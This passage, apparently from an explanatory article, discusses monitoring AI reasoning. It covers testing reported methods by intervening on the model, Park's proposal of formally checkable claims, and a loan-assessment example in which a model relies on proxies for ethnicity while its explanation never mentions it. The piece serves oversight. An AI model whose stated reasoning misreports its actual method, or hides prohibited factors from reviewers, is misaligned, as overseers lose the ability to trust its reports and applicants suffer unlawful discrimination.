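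When a computation is described in words, the description can identify the result correctly but misdescribe the method, so monitors should test a reported method by intervening on the model.

As another safeguard, Park proposes that when a model's reasoning has serious consequences, its most important claims should come in a formal version that a computer can check, because "fluency is not transparency". People could then verify a mathematical result without trusting the model's account of its reasoning. Park acknowledges that a valid proof can still start from false premises or answer the wrong question.

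A proof of the conclusion also doesn't show how the model reached it. This hardly matters for 36 + 59, but it would matter for a model that assesses loan applications if the law forbids it to use an applicant's ethnicity. The model might never mention ethnicity and still rely on a combination of address, name and school that no everyday word describes. A reviewer could detect this by varying those details and comparing the decisions, but would miss it by only searching the explanation for forbidden words.
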